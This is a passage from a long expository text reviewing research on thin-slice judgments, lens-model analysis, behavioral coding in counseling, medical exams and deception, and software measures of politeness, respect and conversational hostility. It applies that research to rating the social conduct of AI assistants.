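The 1992 meta-analysis compared excerpts of different lengths across different studies, which weakens its finding that length makes no difference. The short excerpts might have shown newscasters and the long ones liars, with different judges and different outcomes. These other differences could hide any effect of length.

Such comparisons can be misleading, as an example from the meta-analysis shows. Across all the studies, judges who saw the face and body did better without speech (0.54) than with it (0.28). But in the three studies that tested both conditions, judges did better with speech (0.42) than without it (0.24). Neither difference was statistically significant.

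The best way to test whether clip length matters is to vary it within a single study. Ambady and Rosenthal did this with the teachers, cutting the ten-second clips to five and two seconds and showing them to new judges. For the ten-, five- and two-second clips, the correlations were 0.76, 0.44 and 0.71 for the college teachers and 0.68, 0.47 and 0.31 for the school teachers. The differences were not significant, but with only 13 teachers in each group, a difference would have had to be very large to reach significance.

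A larger experiment did find an effect of length. In *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007) showed 334 people clips of students getting to know a stranger. The clips lasted from five seconds to five minutes. On average, longer clips led to more accurate judgments, although five minutes gave no significant improvement over one. Accuracy for extraversion improved with time, while accuracy for intelligence and negative emotion was about the same after five seconds as after five minutes.

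Extraversion was the easiest quality to judge overall. Agreeableness was the hardest, and its average correlation did not exceed 0.15 until viewers had seen a full minute. This is discouraging for anyone interested in conduct, because agreeableness is the trait in that study most closely connected with consideration for others.

Other studies measured behavior instead of asking for judgments of character, and varied the length of the excerpts. In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019) used six nonverbal behaviors to predict other variables (33, by Murphy and Hall's count). One minute of behavior predicted these variables somewhat less well than the full five minutes. For five of the six behaviors, two minutes did nearly as well as the full five. Similarly, Wang, Chen and Hall (2020) found in *Predictive Validity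 of Thin Slices of Verbal and Nonverbal Behaviors* that single minutes generally predicted less well than the full five, but two or three minutes combined did about as well.

These results show that an excerpt can predict nearly as well as the full interaction, but the full interaction may itself predict little. Murphy and Hall give a hypothetical case in which gaze over five minutes correlates with likeableness at 0.30 and gaze over one minute at 0.26. A researcher might accept that small loss to save four-fifths of the work. But even the full five minutes of gaze would account for only 9 percent of the variance in likeableness.

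Very little of this research used text. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study of how the length of a written excerpt affects accuracy, in which people judged students' personalities from parts of a two-page personal narrative. Judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness generally improved when people read more of the narrative. Judgments of neuroticism were less accurate after reading the complete narrative than after reading shorter portions, because the last fifth was of no use to the readers.

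The participants were also predominantly white, European or American in all the research comparing slices that Murphy and Hall knew of. Since norms differ between communities, the right length for an excerpt could differ too.

### When the outcome is another impression

Judges can agree about someone and all be wrong. Thin-slice studies partly address this problem, because they usually compare the judges' ratings with a standard from outside the group, but that standard is often someone else's impression. The college students who rated their teachers had seen far more of them than the judges had, but both groups may have responded to the same charm. A teacher could then score well with both groups without teaching students much.

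Ambady and Rosenthal anticipated some of this criticism. They excluded studies whose only outcome was self-descriptions or peer ratings, but they accepted ratings by supervisors and other experts, as well as students' ratings of teachers. They argued that such ratings matter in practice because institutions use them to decide pay and promotion. In the teacher study, they also cited evidence that student ratings are related to how much students learn, but recommended that future research measure learning directly.

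The meta-analysis included 16 results on deception, where the outcome was whether the speaker had in fact lied, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. The average correlation for these results was 0.31, compared with 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for social ones. The differences were not significant, but they are in the order we would expect if impressions predict other impressions somewhat better than they predict facts.

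The objection is much weaker for social appropriateness, because the community's considered judgment is the standard there. The objection is still serious when the concern is harm, as the experiments on flattery suggest.

A result can also be better than chance without being large. Carney and colleagues mention research in which individual observers judged the rapport between two people in conversation. The observers did significantly better than chance, but the average correlation was only 0.19. By the formula above, an observer comparing two random conversations would correctly pick the one with more rapport about 56 percent of the time.

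### Little behavior and simple cues

In most of the famous thin-slice studies, people made overall judgments after seeing very little behavior. The results show that the excerpts contained useful information and that people could extract it, but not that the information was in any particular cue or that a program could extract it by counting cues.

A viewer who watches a teacher for two seconds can interpret posture, expression and movement in light of one another, and can draw on a lifetime of experience with teachers. A smile counter applied to the same two seconds records only whether the teacher smiled.

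How much behavior to examine and how simply to measure it are separate choices. A person can form a global judgment of a single sentence or of a year's acquaintance, and a program can count words in either. If one combination predicts well, that is weak evidence that another will. One short reply is enough for a reader to recoil from the offer to imitate a dead father, but a program that counts words and apologies would miss the problem even with access to the whole conversation.

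People can judge from a brief excerpt because one telling moment may be enough for them, but many counts become useful only over many replies. For example, an average of 40 words over 500 casual replies would be good evidence that an assistant is wordy, while a single 40-word reply would be weak evidence.

Some direct evidence supports the use of cues. Murphy and Hall describe a study in which Nguyen and Gatica-Perez took audio cues, such as pauses and the melody of speech, from short excerpts of job interviews. The cues predicted how hireable observers thought the applicants were after the whole interview, although cues from the full interview always predicted this better. In a study by Roter and colleagues, three separate minutes of coded speech from a medical visit predicted other people's judgments of rapport about as well as the full 15 minutes did. Developers need results like these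 because they link measured behavior to a global judgment. However, the results apply only to the cues and settings that the researchers tested, and the success of human judges in other studies does not strengthen or extend them.

A monitor also has to pick out the bad replies of a single system, a task that much of this research did not address. The teacher experiments compared people, testing whether those who seemed warmer in a clip got better ratings overall. A cue that identifies the warmest of 13 teachers might not identify the moment when one of them said something hurtful.

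Ambady and Rosenthal recommend using thin slices only under certain conditions, even with human judges. The quality being judged should be interpersonal or emotional, the judges should see the person in the situation that the outcome concerns, and researchers should average several judges' ratings instead of relying on one judge. A developer could follow this advice when collecting ratings of an AI's replies. Raters might read short excerpts from the relevant kind of conversation, which would let them cover many more conversations in the same time. However, a serious fault that occurs once in a long conversation will usually fall outside the excerpt.

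### Language models and 128 science talks

Language models can also save labor by doing the reading. In *The Art of Audience Engagement*, Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 1.5, both long superseded, to rate the quality of science talks from transcripts. In each talk, a graduate student or faculty member presented their own research for 8 to 12 minutes. The team had 128 talks after discarding poor recordings.

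Each model rated every talk in full, along with eight excerpts of increasing length that all began at the start of the talk. The team used five differently worded instructions per model, which produced 11,520 ratings in total. They correlated each excerpt's rating with the rating the same model gave the full talk under the same instruction. The average correlations were as follows.

| Share of the talk | Average correlation with the full talk |
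|---|---|
| 1% (about 15 words) | 0.19 |
| 5% (about 60 words) | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.72 |

Schmälzle and colleagues conclude that the first tenth of a talk is nearly enough to predict its overall evaluation. The pattern appeared with both models and was broadly similar for all the instructions, so it was not caused by the wording of any one instruction. But the study's design makes the correlations hard to interpret, for two reasons.

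The same model rated both the excerpt and the whole talk. If it overrates polished sentences, it will overrate a polished speaker both times, and the two ratings will agree whether or not the talk was good. The correlation therefore measures how early in a talk the model's rating gets close to its final value.

The excerpt is also part of the full talk. Suppose a talk had ten equal parts whose quality was unrelated, and the overall rating was their average. The first part would still correlate with the whole at √(1/10), or about 0.32. The observed figure of 0.61 is well above that, so overlap alone probably doesn't explain the early rise. But for half a talk, the same calculation gives 0.71, almost exactly what the team observed.

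To check the models against people, the team recruited 60 human raters. Internal tests had suggested that people would struggle to read entire transcripts, so the raters read only the first 20 percent of 24 conversations. Their average ratings correlated with the models' at 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.40 to 0.86), which is fairly good evidence that the models and the raters judged the openings similarly. No human rater read a whole conversation, so the study cannot show that the opening predicts what people would think of the rest.

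Like the undergraduates who judged the silent teachers, the models made global judgments, so their success with 60 words is not evidence that a specific cue, such as sentence length or the number of filler words, predicts ratings. The team deliberately kept filler words in the transcripts, so a researcher could count every "um" in the first tenth of each talk and test whether the counts predict how people rate the whole talk.

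## What trained coders learn by counting behaviors

In behavioral coding, people or software record behavior using a fixed set of defined categories. Counting every "um" in a talk is a simple example. Trained coders have done this kind of work for decades with counseling sessions, medical examinations and recordings of people lying. Researchers can check the counts against something outside the conversation, such as whether a client later drank less, how much training a doctor had, or whether a speaker was lying.

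### The lens model

A cue can be related to the truth about a person, to an observer's opinion of that person, or to both. The lens model separates these relationships. An observer can't see the truth directly and must infer it from cues, which act like a lens between the two. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the model to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who developed an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider.

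A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it is linked to the truth, and its utilization is how strongly it is linked to the observer's judgment. The observer's achievement, or accuracy, is the correlation between their judgment and the truth.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists in 1955. Ten of them estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. He also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the test scores and with each psychologist's estimates. From these correlations, a researcher can tell whether a psychologist went wrong by relying on poor features or did as well as the features allowed.

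The lens model equation makes this precise. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one to predict the truth and one to predict the judgment. Then

achievement = *G* × *R*e × *R*s + *C* × √((1 − *R*e²)(1 − *R*s²))

*R*e is the correlation between the truth and the first formula's predictions, so it measures how well the cues predict the truth. *R*s is the correlation between the judgment and the second formula's predictions, and it is high when the observer applies one rule consistently. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high when the observer gives the cues the right relative weights. *C* is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if, for example, the observer notices something useful that the researcher did not measure.

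Suppose observers read replies from helpline volunteers and judge how well each volunteer understood the caller's problem. The volunteers also take a quiz about the problem, which serves as the truth. A researcher counts the words in each reply and the details it mentions from the caller's story, and finds these correlations:

| Cue | With the quiz score | With the observers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
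| Details from the caller's story | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Number of words | 0 | 0.80 |

If the two cues are uncorrelated with each other, *R*e is 0.60, *R*s is √(0.30² + 0.80²) = 0.85, and *G* is 0.30/0.85 = 0.35. If *C* is zero, achievement is 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.18. Observers who were just as consistent but relied entirely on details would reach 0.51.

Word count has zero correlation with understanding, but a developer who tested it against these observers' ratings would get a correlation of 0.80 and might conclude that it was an excellent measure of understanding.

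No quiz measures social appropriateness, but the model still applies if the community's considered judgment stands in for the truth and a quicker or more partial judgment, such as the user's own rating, goes on the other side.

The results also depend on which cues the researcher chooses. Murphy and Hall point out that judges in an exploratory study can be accurate even when none of the measured cues explains why, presumably because the judges used cues that nobody measured.

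### Counting questions and reflections in counseling

Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. The counselor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. Coders count behaviors that the method recommends, including open questions, affirmations and reflections (restating or building on what the client has said). They also count behaviors it discourages, such as warnings, confrontations and unsolicited advice. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* reports on a trial that used such codes and gives "You need to stop using drugs" as an example of a discouraged statement.

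The same coders usually also give the whole session global ratings for qualities such as empathy and "MI spirit", which is how well the counselor follows the approach overall. Many studies also count the client's statements in favor of changing ("change talk") and against it ("sustain talk").

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of them in treatment trials for alcohol or other drugs. The outcome was usually the amount of risky behavior at follow-up, so a negative correlation in the lower rows of this table indicates a better outcome.

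| Measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended counselor behaviors (count) | Change talk (count) | 0.55 |
| Recommended counselor behaviors (count) | Sustain talk (count) | 0.40 |
| Recommended behaviors as a share of the counselor's coded behaviors | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.11 |
| Change talk (count) | Later risky behavior | about 0 |
| Sustain talk (count) | Later risky behavior | 0.19 |
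| Change talk (share) | Later risky behavior | −0.16 |

The second correlation is a reason to be suspicious of the first, because good counseling was supposed to reduce sustain talk. Part of the explanation may be session length, which ranged from 15 minutes to two hours. In a long session both people say more of everything, so almost any two counts will rise together. Magill and colleagues accept that this could account for some of the correlation, though not all of it. They also argue that a good counselor lets clients explore both sides. When they used shares instead of counts, the link between the counselor's behavior and the client's fell to 0.11. A monitor that counted supportive phrases per conversation would have the same problem with long conversations.

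Magill and colleagues did not test whether counts of the counselor's behavior directly predicted the outcome. If the counselor influenced the outcome only through the balance of the client's talk, the combined link would be 0.11 × −0.16, or about −0.02, which is too small to be of practical use.

Global ratings of empathy and MI spirit predicted later behavior no better. Their correlations with it were about 0.04 in size and not statistically significant. *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome* (Pace et al., 2017) covered 19 studies and 2,614 people and found a similar result. Coders gave higher global ratings to sessions with more recommended behaviors and fewer discouraged ones, but those ratings did not significantly predict clinical outcomes.

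Empathy may still matter despite this result. The counselors in Magill and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, so few scored low, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations. Magill and colleagues recommend studying the question in ordinary practice, where skill presumably varies more.

The client's words predicted the outcome better than any measure of the counselor did. Sustain talk may only be a sign that a client was unlikely to change anyway, but a developer could reasonably examine users' replies as well as the assistant's. These categories are rather coarse. "I should cut down" and "I poured the whisky away this morning" both count as change talk, though the second seems more promising. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, found that some subtypes of change and sustain talk were more useful than others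 for predicting outcomes.

### Checklists and examiners

Medical schools often test students and doctors with an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between stations, each with a short task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner can tick off specific actions on a checklist, give a global rating, or do both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) started a long argument about whether checklists or global ratings are better. At two psychiatry stations, global ratings rose with the candidates' experience but checklist scores did not. This is probably because an experienced doctor who suspects the diagnosis after three questions skips the other twelve, and so gets fewer ticks than a thorough beginner. The team's next study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges,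 McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), started from the premise that experts interview differently from novices and that examiners' measures had not traditionally allowed for this. It used videos of medical students, residents and family physicians to look for objective differences in interviewing style.

Two other studies support the case against checklists. In one, led by Hodges's co-author Regehr, experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and had better validity. Adding a checklist did not improve the ratings. In the other, *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which studied 144 trainees, the checklist had poor reliability and correlated with a global performance scale at only 0.19. The global scale correlated with a written knowledge test at 0.27. The checklist's correlation with the test was 0.14, which was not significantly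 different from zero.

Wood and Pugh later questioned whether a result from two psychiatry stations applied to medicine in general. They analyzed 27 stations from examinations of first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. Only one station had global ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the remaining 13 fit neither pattern. Wood and Pugh conclude that examiners should choose a measure to suit the examination's purpose.

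*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, supports checklists even more strongly. Among 45 physicians, both a checklist and a global rating distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five-point scales instead of yes-or-no boxes, which may have helped.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile these results. A heart scan requires certain views, so an expert who skips one has made a mistake. An expert interviewer, however, can skip a question because she no longer needs the answer. Casual conversation is more like the interview. A checklist for Alex's robot might include greeting him, asking a question and mentioning the weekend, but a robot that did all three every morning would soon be tiresome.

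### Cues to lying

Deception research is a rigorous test for cues because the researcher knows who lied. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarizes the typical experiment. Participants, usually students, make true or false statements on video, coders record their behavior, and other people guess who is lying. Across 206 studies, the guesses were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Professionals who routinely assess credibility did no better than lay people.

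DePaulo and colleagues (2003), whose meta-analysis Hartwig and Bond used, examined 158 cues from 120 studies and found that most were weakly related to lying or not related at all. Fidgeting, blushing and avoiding eye contact were not systematically linked to lying. Liars did tend to speak for less time, include fewer details and tell less plausible stories. Even if none of the 158 cues were related to lying, about eight would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

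People's beliefs about how liars behave can have little effect on whom they judge to be lying. In surveys, the most common belief in 51 of 58 countries was that liars avoid eye contact. This suggested that people guess badly because they rely on the wrong cues, rather than because even the right cues reveal little. But when Hartwig and Bond compared 66 cues with people's actual judgments, across 153 samples, eye contact correlated with judgments of lying at only −0.15. Developers who ask raters why they disliked a reply should likewise expect some to give reasons that had little effect on their ratings.

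The number of details correlated much more strongly, at −0.37 with judgments of lying and −0.20 with actual lying. People were right to distrust vague stories, but they relied on vagueness too much. In general, the cues people used closely matched the valid ones (*G* in the lens model was high), but the cues predicted lying poorly (*R*e was low). Hartwig and Bond conclude that training people to look for better cues would help less than making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. A developer could try the same with an AI by writing test conversations in which good and bad assistants are likely to give very different replies.

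The strongest correlates of judgments of lying were impressions of incompetence (0.59) and ambivalence (0.49). Both are global judgments too, so the correlations relate one impression to another and don't identify a behavior that a programmer could count.

Suppose that half of all statements are lies and that the number of details is normally distributed, with the same spread for lies and truths. A correlation of −0.20 then means the best cutoff on the number of details would classify about 58 percent of statements correctly. This is slightly better than people do, but of little use for deciding whether a particular person lied.

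Luke (2019) used simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* to show that small studies and the tendency to publish positive results may have greatly inflated many published estimates for deception cues. With 40 participants, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10 and journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate from a study of that size will be at least three times the true value.

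Combining cues does not remove the problem. The deception researcher ten Brinke and her colleagues once reported that four signs together predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether people's appeals were truthful. The signs were a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe". According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the finding did not hold up when she tested it on new cases. Levine, another deception researcher, complains that research on cues has many overfitted models and relatively little testing on new data.

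### Why some counts work better than others

Part of the difference is how closely the count is tied to the concept. Reflections are by definition part of motivational interviewing, so counting them measures part of the method itself. Likewise, a required view of the heart is part of a competent scan. Missing details are only a possible side effect of lying, and an honest person with a poor memory also leaves details out. In conversation, the number of unrequested suggestions measures unsolicited advice fairly directly, while word count measures it indirectly. Even a close tie to the concept does not guarantee good results, as the outcomes in counseling show.

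A useful count must also mean much the same thing in different situations. Fewer questions can mean that a student forgot to ask them or that an expert didn't need to. In Magill and colleagues' data, the link between sustain talk and worse outcomes was consistent across studies, while the link between recommended counselor behaviors and sustain talk varied a good deal. The first link is therefore more likely to hold in a new clinic.

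One session's count of a rare behavior gives little information about how counselors differ, even if coders record every instance correctly. Suppose counselors ask an average of 20 open questions per session, with a standard deviation of 8 between counselors, and each session's count varies randomly around the counselor's own rate. For random events of this kind, the variance due to chance equals the average count, so the reliability of one session's count is 64/(64 + 20), or 0.76. If a behavior occurs only once per session on average and counselors differ by the same proportion, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the reliability falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 1), or 0.14.

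Some qualities take more behavior to judge than others. In *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors*, Chakravarthula, Baucom and colleagues (2019) found that software could estimate positive and negative emotion from fairly short stretches of couples' speech but needed much longer ones for problem-solving. They note that "Shut up!" is enough to show anger, but two words are too few to judge how engaged someone is. A rare cue can therefore justify flagging a particular reply even if it is a poor way to compare speakers.

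### The case for counting

Defenders of counting say that it is more reliable than global judgment, cheaper, easier to audit and harder to bias by reputation.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. In the trial that used the counseling codes, raters agreed so poorly on the global ratings that the researchers dropped them and kept the counts. The heart ultrasound checklist was also more reliable than the global rating, but the emergency care checklist was the least reliable of its study's measures. Reliability can also mean either agreement between raters or consistency between stations. Two examiners may agree on every checklist item at one station, yet the candidate's score there may be a poor predictor of her score at the next. Regehr's finding in favor of global ratings was about consistency between stations, which is closer to what a developer needs to know about an assistant that will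 have many different conversations.

Counting behaviors by hand takes a lot of time. Murphy and Hall mention one study in which training coders for motivational interviewing took more than 40 hours over four weeks, and another, on family interactions, in which training took six months. Coders in a third project timed doctors' gaze throughout some 2,000 medical visits. A global rating usually takes less time. Only software makes counting quick, and we can't yet assume that it counts what a trained person would.

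Counts are easier to audit than ratings. If a coder records four pieces of unsolicited advice, anyone can ask to see the four sentences and dispute them. A score of 2 out of 5 for empathy is much harder to check. The ultrasound researchers add that separate checklist scores can be used as feedback on separate skills. But someone has to choose what goes on the checklist, and *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study of medical students in Saudi Arabia, warns that a checklist often fails to capture why a candidate did badly.

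The same study describes global ratings as open to subjectivity and bias. A speaker's reputation would plausibly affect an overall impression more than a count of questions, but none of the comparisons above tested this. A researcher could test it by giving coders the same transcripts under different names and seeing which scores changed more. In the small-talk study, raters judged replies without knowing which speaker had produced them, which also guards against the influence of reputation. Counts that need interpretation could be biased too, since a coder who admires a counselor may hear "You could always call her" as support instead of advice.

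Another argument for counting, with more evidence behind it, comes from Karelaia and Hogarth, who analyzed 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average achievement was 0.55. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have averaged 0.64. People often know roughly which cues matter but lose accuracy by weighing them differently from case to case. Judges also matched the correct weights less well when there were more than three cues.

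The formula leaves out whatever the judge notices beyond the listed cues, which *C* measures. *C* averaged only 0.05, but in most of the tasks the researchers gave the judges a list of cue values. When judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as readers of a conversation do, *C* averaged 0.13. With the other quantities at their averages, *C* would have to reach about 0.35 for a judge to do as well as her own formula. Counting should therefore do better than an inconsistent reader in many ordinary cases. It would not help with the two condolences, because the formula leaves out what distinguishes them.

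## What software can read from the words

The formulas that outperformed inconsistent judges were given cue values, but a program that monitors conversation has to get them from the words. It can look the words up in a list, apply weights learned from examples people have rated, or prompt a language model. The newer methods can use more of the context, but they make it harder to tell why a sentence got its score.

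### From word lists to language models

A sentiment lexicon lists words with a number for how positive or negative each one is. A program finds the listed words in a sentence and adds up their numbers. Suppose Alex, the care-home resident, tells the robot, "Great, another card signed 'with love' from a son who isn't happy to visit." With a simple lexicon that gives "great", "love" and "happy" 3 points each, the sentence scores 9, although Alex is plainly hurt.

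The program scores all three words incorrectly because "happy" is negated, "love" is the son's word, and "great" is ironic. Negation is the easiest to handle. VADER, a widely used lexicon, has rules for it, and a rule that reversed the score for "happy" would bring the total down to 3. The sentence would still count as positive, so a monitor that compared the robot's tone with Alex's would rate a cheerful reply as appropriate.

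A trained classifier learns its weights from sentences that people have rated. The simplest kind, called a bag of words, ignores word order. It gives each word a weight, chosen so that the weighted totals match the ratings as closely as possible. Researchers can add features that depend on grammar, or fine-tune a neural network such as BERT, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

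With a large language model, a developer can replace most of the rated examples with written instructions. To get a score, the developer can ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

### Politeness in written requests

In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues trained a classifier on requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated how polite each of almost 11,000 requests was, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The classifier used individual words and 20 politeness strategies, such as thanking, apologizing and hedging.

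Wikipedia requests with "please" in the middle ("Could you please say more") had an average rating of 0.49, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, while those that began with it ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30. A bag-of-words model misses this difference because it ignores word order. Requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87. Sentiment made little difference, with averages of 0.12 for requests containing positive words from a lexicon and −0.13 for those containing negative ones.

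The classifier labeled 83.8 percent of the Wikipedia requests and 78.2 percent of the Stack Exchange requests correctly. New human raters labeled 86.7 and 80.9 percent correctly. A monitor would be less accurate than the classifier was in this test, which included only the most and least polite quarters of the requests. A monitor would also have to score the middle half, where all five original raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite at most 8 percent of the time.

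Accuracy also fell when the setting changed. A classifier trained on Wikipedia requests correctly classified 67.5 percent of the Stack Exchange requests, although both sets consist of short written requests in English. Accuracy could fall further in a care home, which differs from Wikipedia much more than Stack Exchange does.

Even a perfectly accurate politeness score would need interpreting. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors became less polite after winning election to a higher position. This fits the theory that people with more power have less need to soften their requests, so a lower score may reflect a new role rather than worse conduct.

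### Respect in police stops

In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) analyzed transcripts of 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California. Seventy people read a sample of 414 remarks by officers, each with whatever the driver had said just before, and rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. At least ten people rated each remark. Two qualities, which the team called Respect and Formality, explained most of the variation in the ratings.

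The team then counted features such as apologies, reassurances and formal titles, and fitted a linear formula to the ratings. The formula accounted for about 26 percent of the variance in Respect, a correlation of about 0.51. Its typical error was 0.840, almost the same as the 0.842 for an average rater compared with the others. Single raters are noisy, so matching one is a modest result. Giving every remark the average score would have produced an error of about 1. The team also chose the features using the same 414 remarks, so the formula may fit new ones less well.

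The formula is too imprecise to rate a single remark reliably, but many of its errors cancel out over thousands. When the team applied it to 36,738 remarks, officers' language was less respectful toward Black drivers than toward white drivers, even after controlling for the officer's race, any search and the outcome of the stop. Black drivers were 61 percent more likely than white drivers to hear a remark from the least respectful tenth. Human ratings of the 414 remarks, made without knowing the drivers' race, also showed a disparity, so the finding does not depend on the formula alone.

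Errors average out only if they are unrelated to the groups being compared. The formula scores informal titles such as "my man" as disrespectful. If one group of drivers tends to hear "my man" as friendly, the formula will consistently underrate the respect shown to that group, and collecting more remarks will not correct this.

### Forecasting when a conversation will turn hostile

Predicting what people will do next from their words is harder than judging whether the words are polite or respectful. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, collected 1,270 conversations between Wikipedia editors and arranged them in pairs. Both conversations in a pair took place on the same discussion page and began civilly, but one ended in a personal attack. A program was given the first comment and first reply from each conversation and had to pick which of the two would turn hostile,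 a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the forecast used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Word count | about 50% |
| Sentiment lexicon | 55.4% |
| Bag of words | 56.7% |
| Politeness strategies | 60.5% |
| Toxicity classifier | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and type of opening remark | 61.6% |
| All of the previous row plus the toxicity classifier | 64.9% |
| Majority vote of three people (100 pairs) | 72.0% |

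Conversations that opened with a direct question, or with a sentence beginning with "you", were more likely to end in an attack, while those that opened with greetings, thanks or hedges were more likely to stay civil. Word count, which clearly separated language models from people in the small-talk study, did not help predict either outcome.

Current systems read the whole conversation as it unfolds and can raise an alarm after any comment. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 Reddit conversations, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. The best model, Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for CRAFT, a 2019 system. Versions of the leading models that could not use the earlier conversation were at most 2.5 percentage points less accurate, so most of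 the usable information was apparently in the latest comment.

Gemma2 is small by today's standards, and a stronger model might do better, but human volunteers did not do better overall. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, gave nine volunteers the same task on 84 of the conversations. In their second round, the volunteers were correct about 70 percent of the time. They raised false alarms in only 15.6 percent of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2 percent for Gemma2, but they missed 44 percent of the attacks. They seemed to avoid predicting an attack when they expected the conversation to calm down.

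Kim and colleagues built a system that imitates this patience. When Gemma2 is about to raise an alarm, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the system waits if at least eight of them look calm. On the full test set, false alarms fell from 34.3 to 26.7 percent of civil conversations. Accuracy stayed at 70.9 percent because the system also missed more attacks. The simulated replies were useful mainly for deciding when to wait. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) reported better forecasts from the consensus of many simulated continuations, but when Kim's team averaged forecasts over simulated replies, accuracy was 70.2 percent.

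All these tests used equal numbers of hostile and civil conversations, but hostility is much rarer in real life. Suppose one conversation in 100 turns hostile. In 10,000 conversations, the patient system would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks and raise about 2,640 false alarms, so roughly 39 of every 40 alarms would be false. A monitor for an assistant that usually behaves well would have the same problem.

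### Social signals in clinical transcripts

In *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could recover human ratings of 20 social signals, including warmth, dominance and sadness, from transcripts of medical visits. Trained coders had rated each signal in excerpts of about three minutes from recordings of 91 visits between 2002 and 2006. The team transcribed the recordings, which yielded 508 usable transcripts, and treated each signal as a yes-or-no question, such as whether warmth was above average or whether any sadness was present.

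Some answers were nearly always "no", so the team used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Always answering "no" therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The table compares BERT models fine-tuned for each signal with LLaMA 3.1, a large but now superseded language model that received only instructions and a few examples.

| Signal | Excerpts rated "yes" | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted LLaMA |
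|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's engagement | 85% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Doctor's warmth | 49% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Doctor's empathy | 8% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Patient's distress | 5% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Doctor's respect | 5% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Patient's sadness | 4% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Patient's nervousness | 3% | 0.60 | 0.73 |

LLaMA did little better than guessing on warmth, but BERT detected it after training, so the words did contain the information. A poor result from one model is therefore weak evidence that text lacks a signal. Text is more likely to lack a signal for respect, because neither method found one. Results for sadness, nervousness and irritation were also rather weak. But these signals were rare, so BERT had few examples to learn from, and the study can't fully separate a lack of information from a lack of data.

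Rare signals also produce erratic results. The coders marked the doctor as irritated in only two excerpts. LLaMA reached 0.95 for this signal in one setup, the highest figure in the study, but irritation was the hardest signal in another of the study's analyses.

The transcripts that were hardest for the language models often came from physical examinations, where the doctor gave brief instructions and most of what happened was nonverbal. Others showed anxious patients with reassuring doctors, or patients frustrated with their earlier care. The hard transcripts contained far fewer polite and positive words than the easy ones, and Bedmutha and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on such words. If so, prompted language models have some of the same weaknesses as a lexicon.

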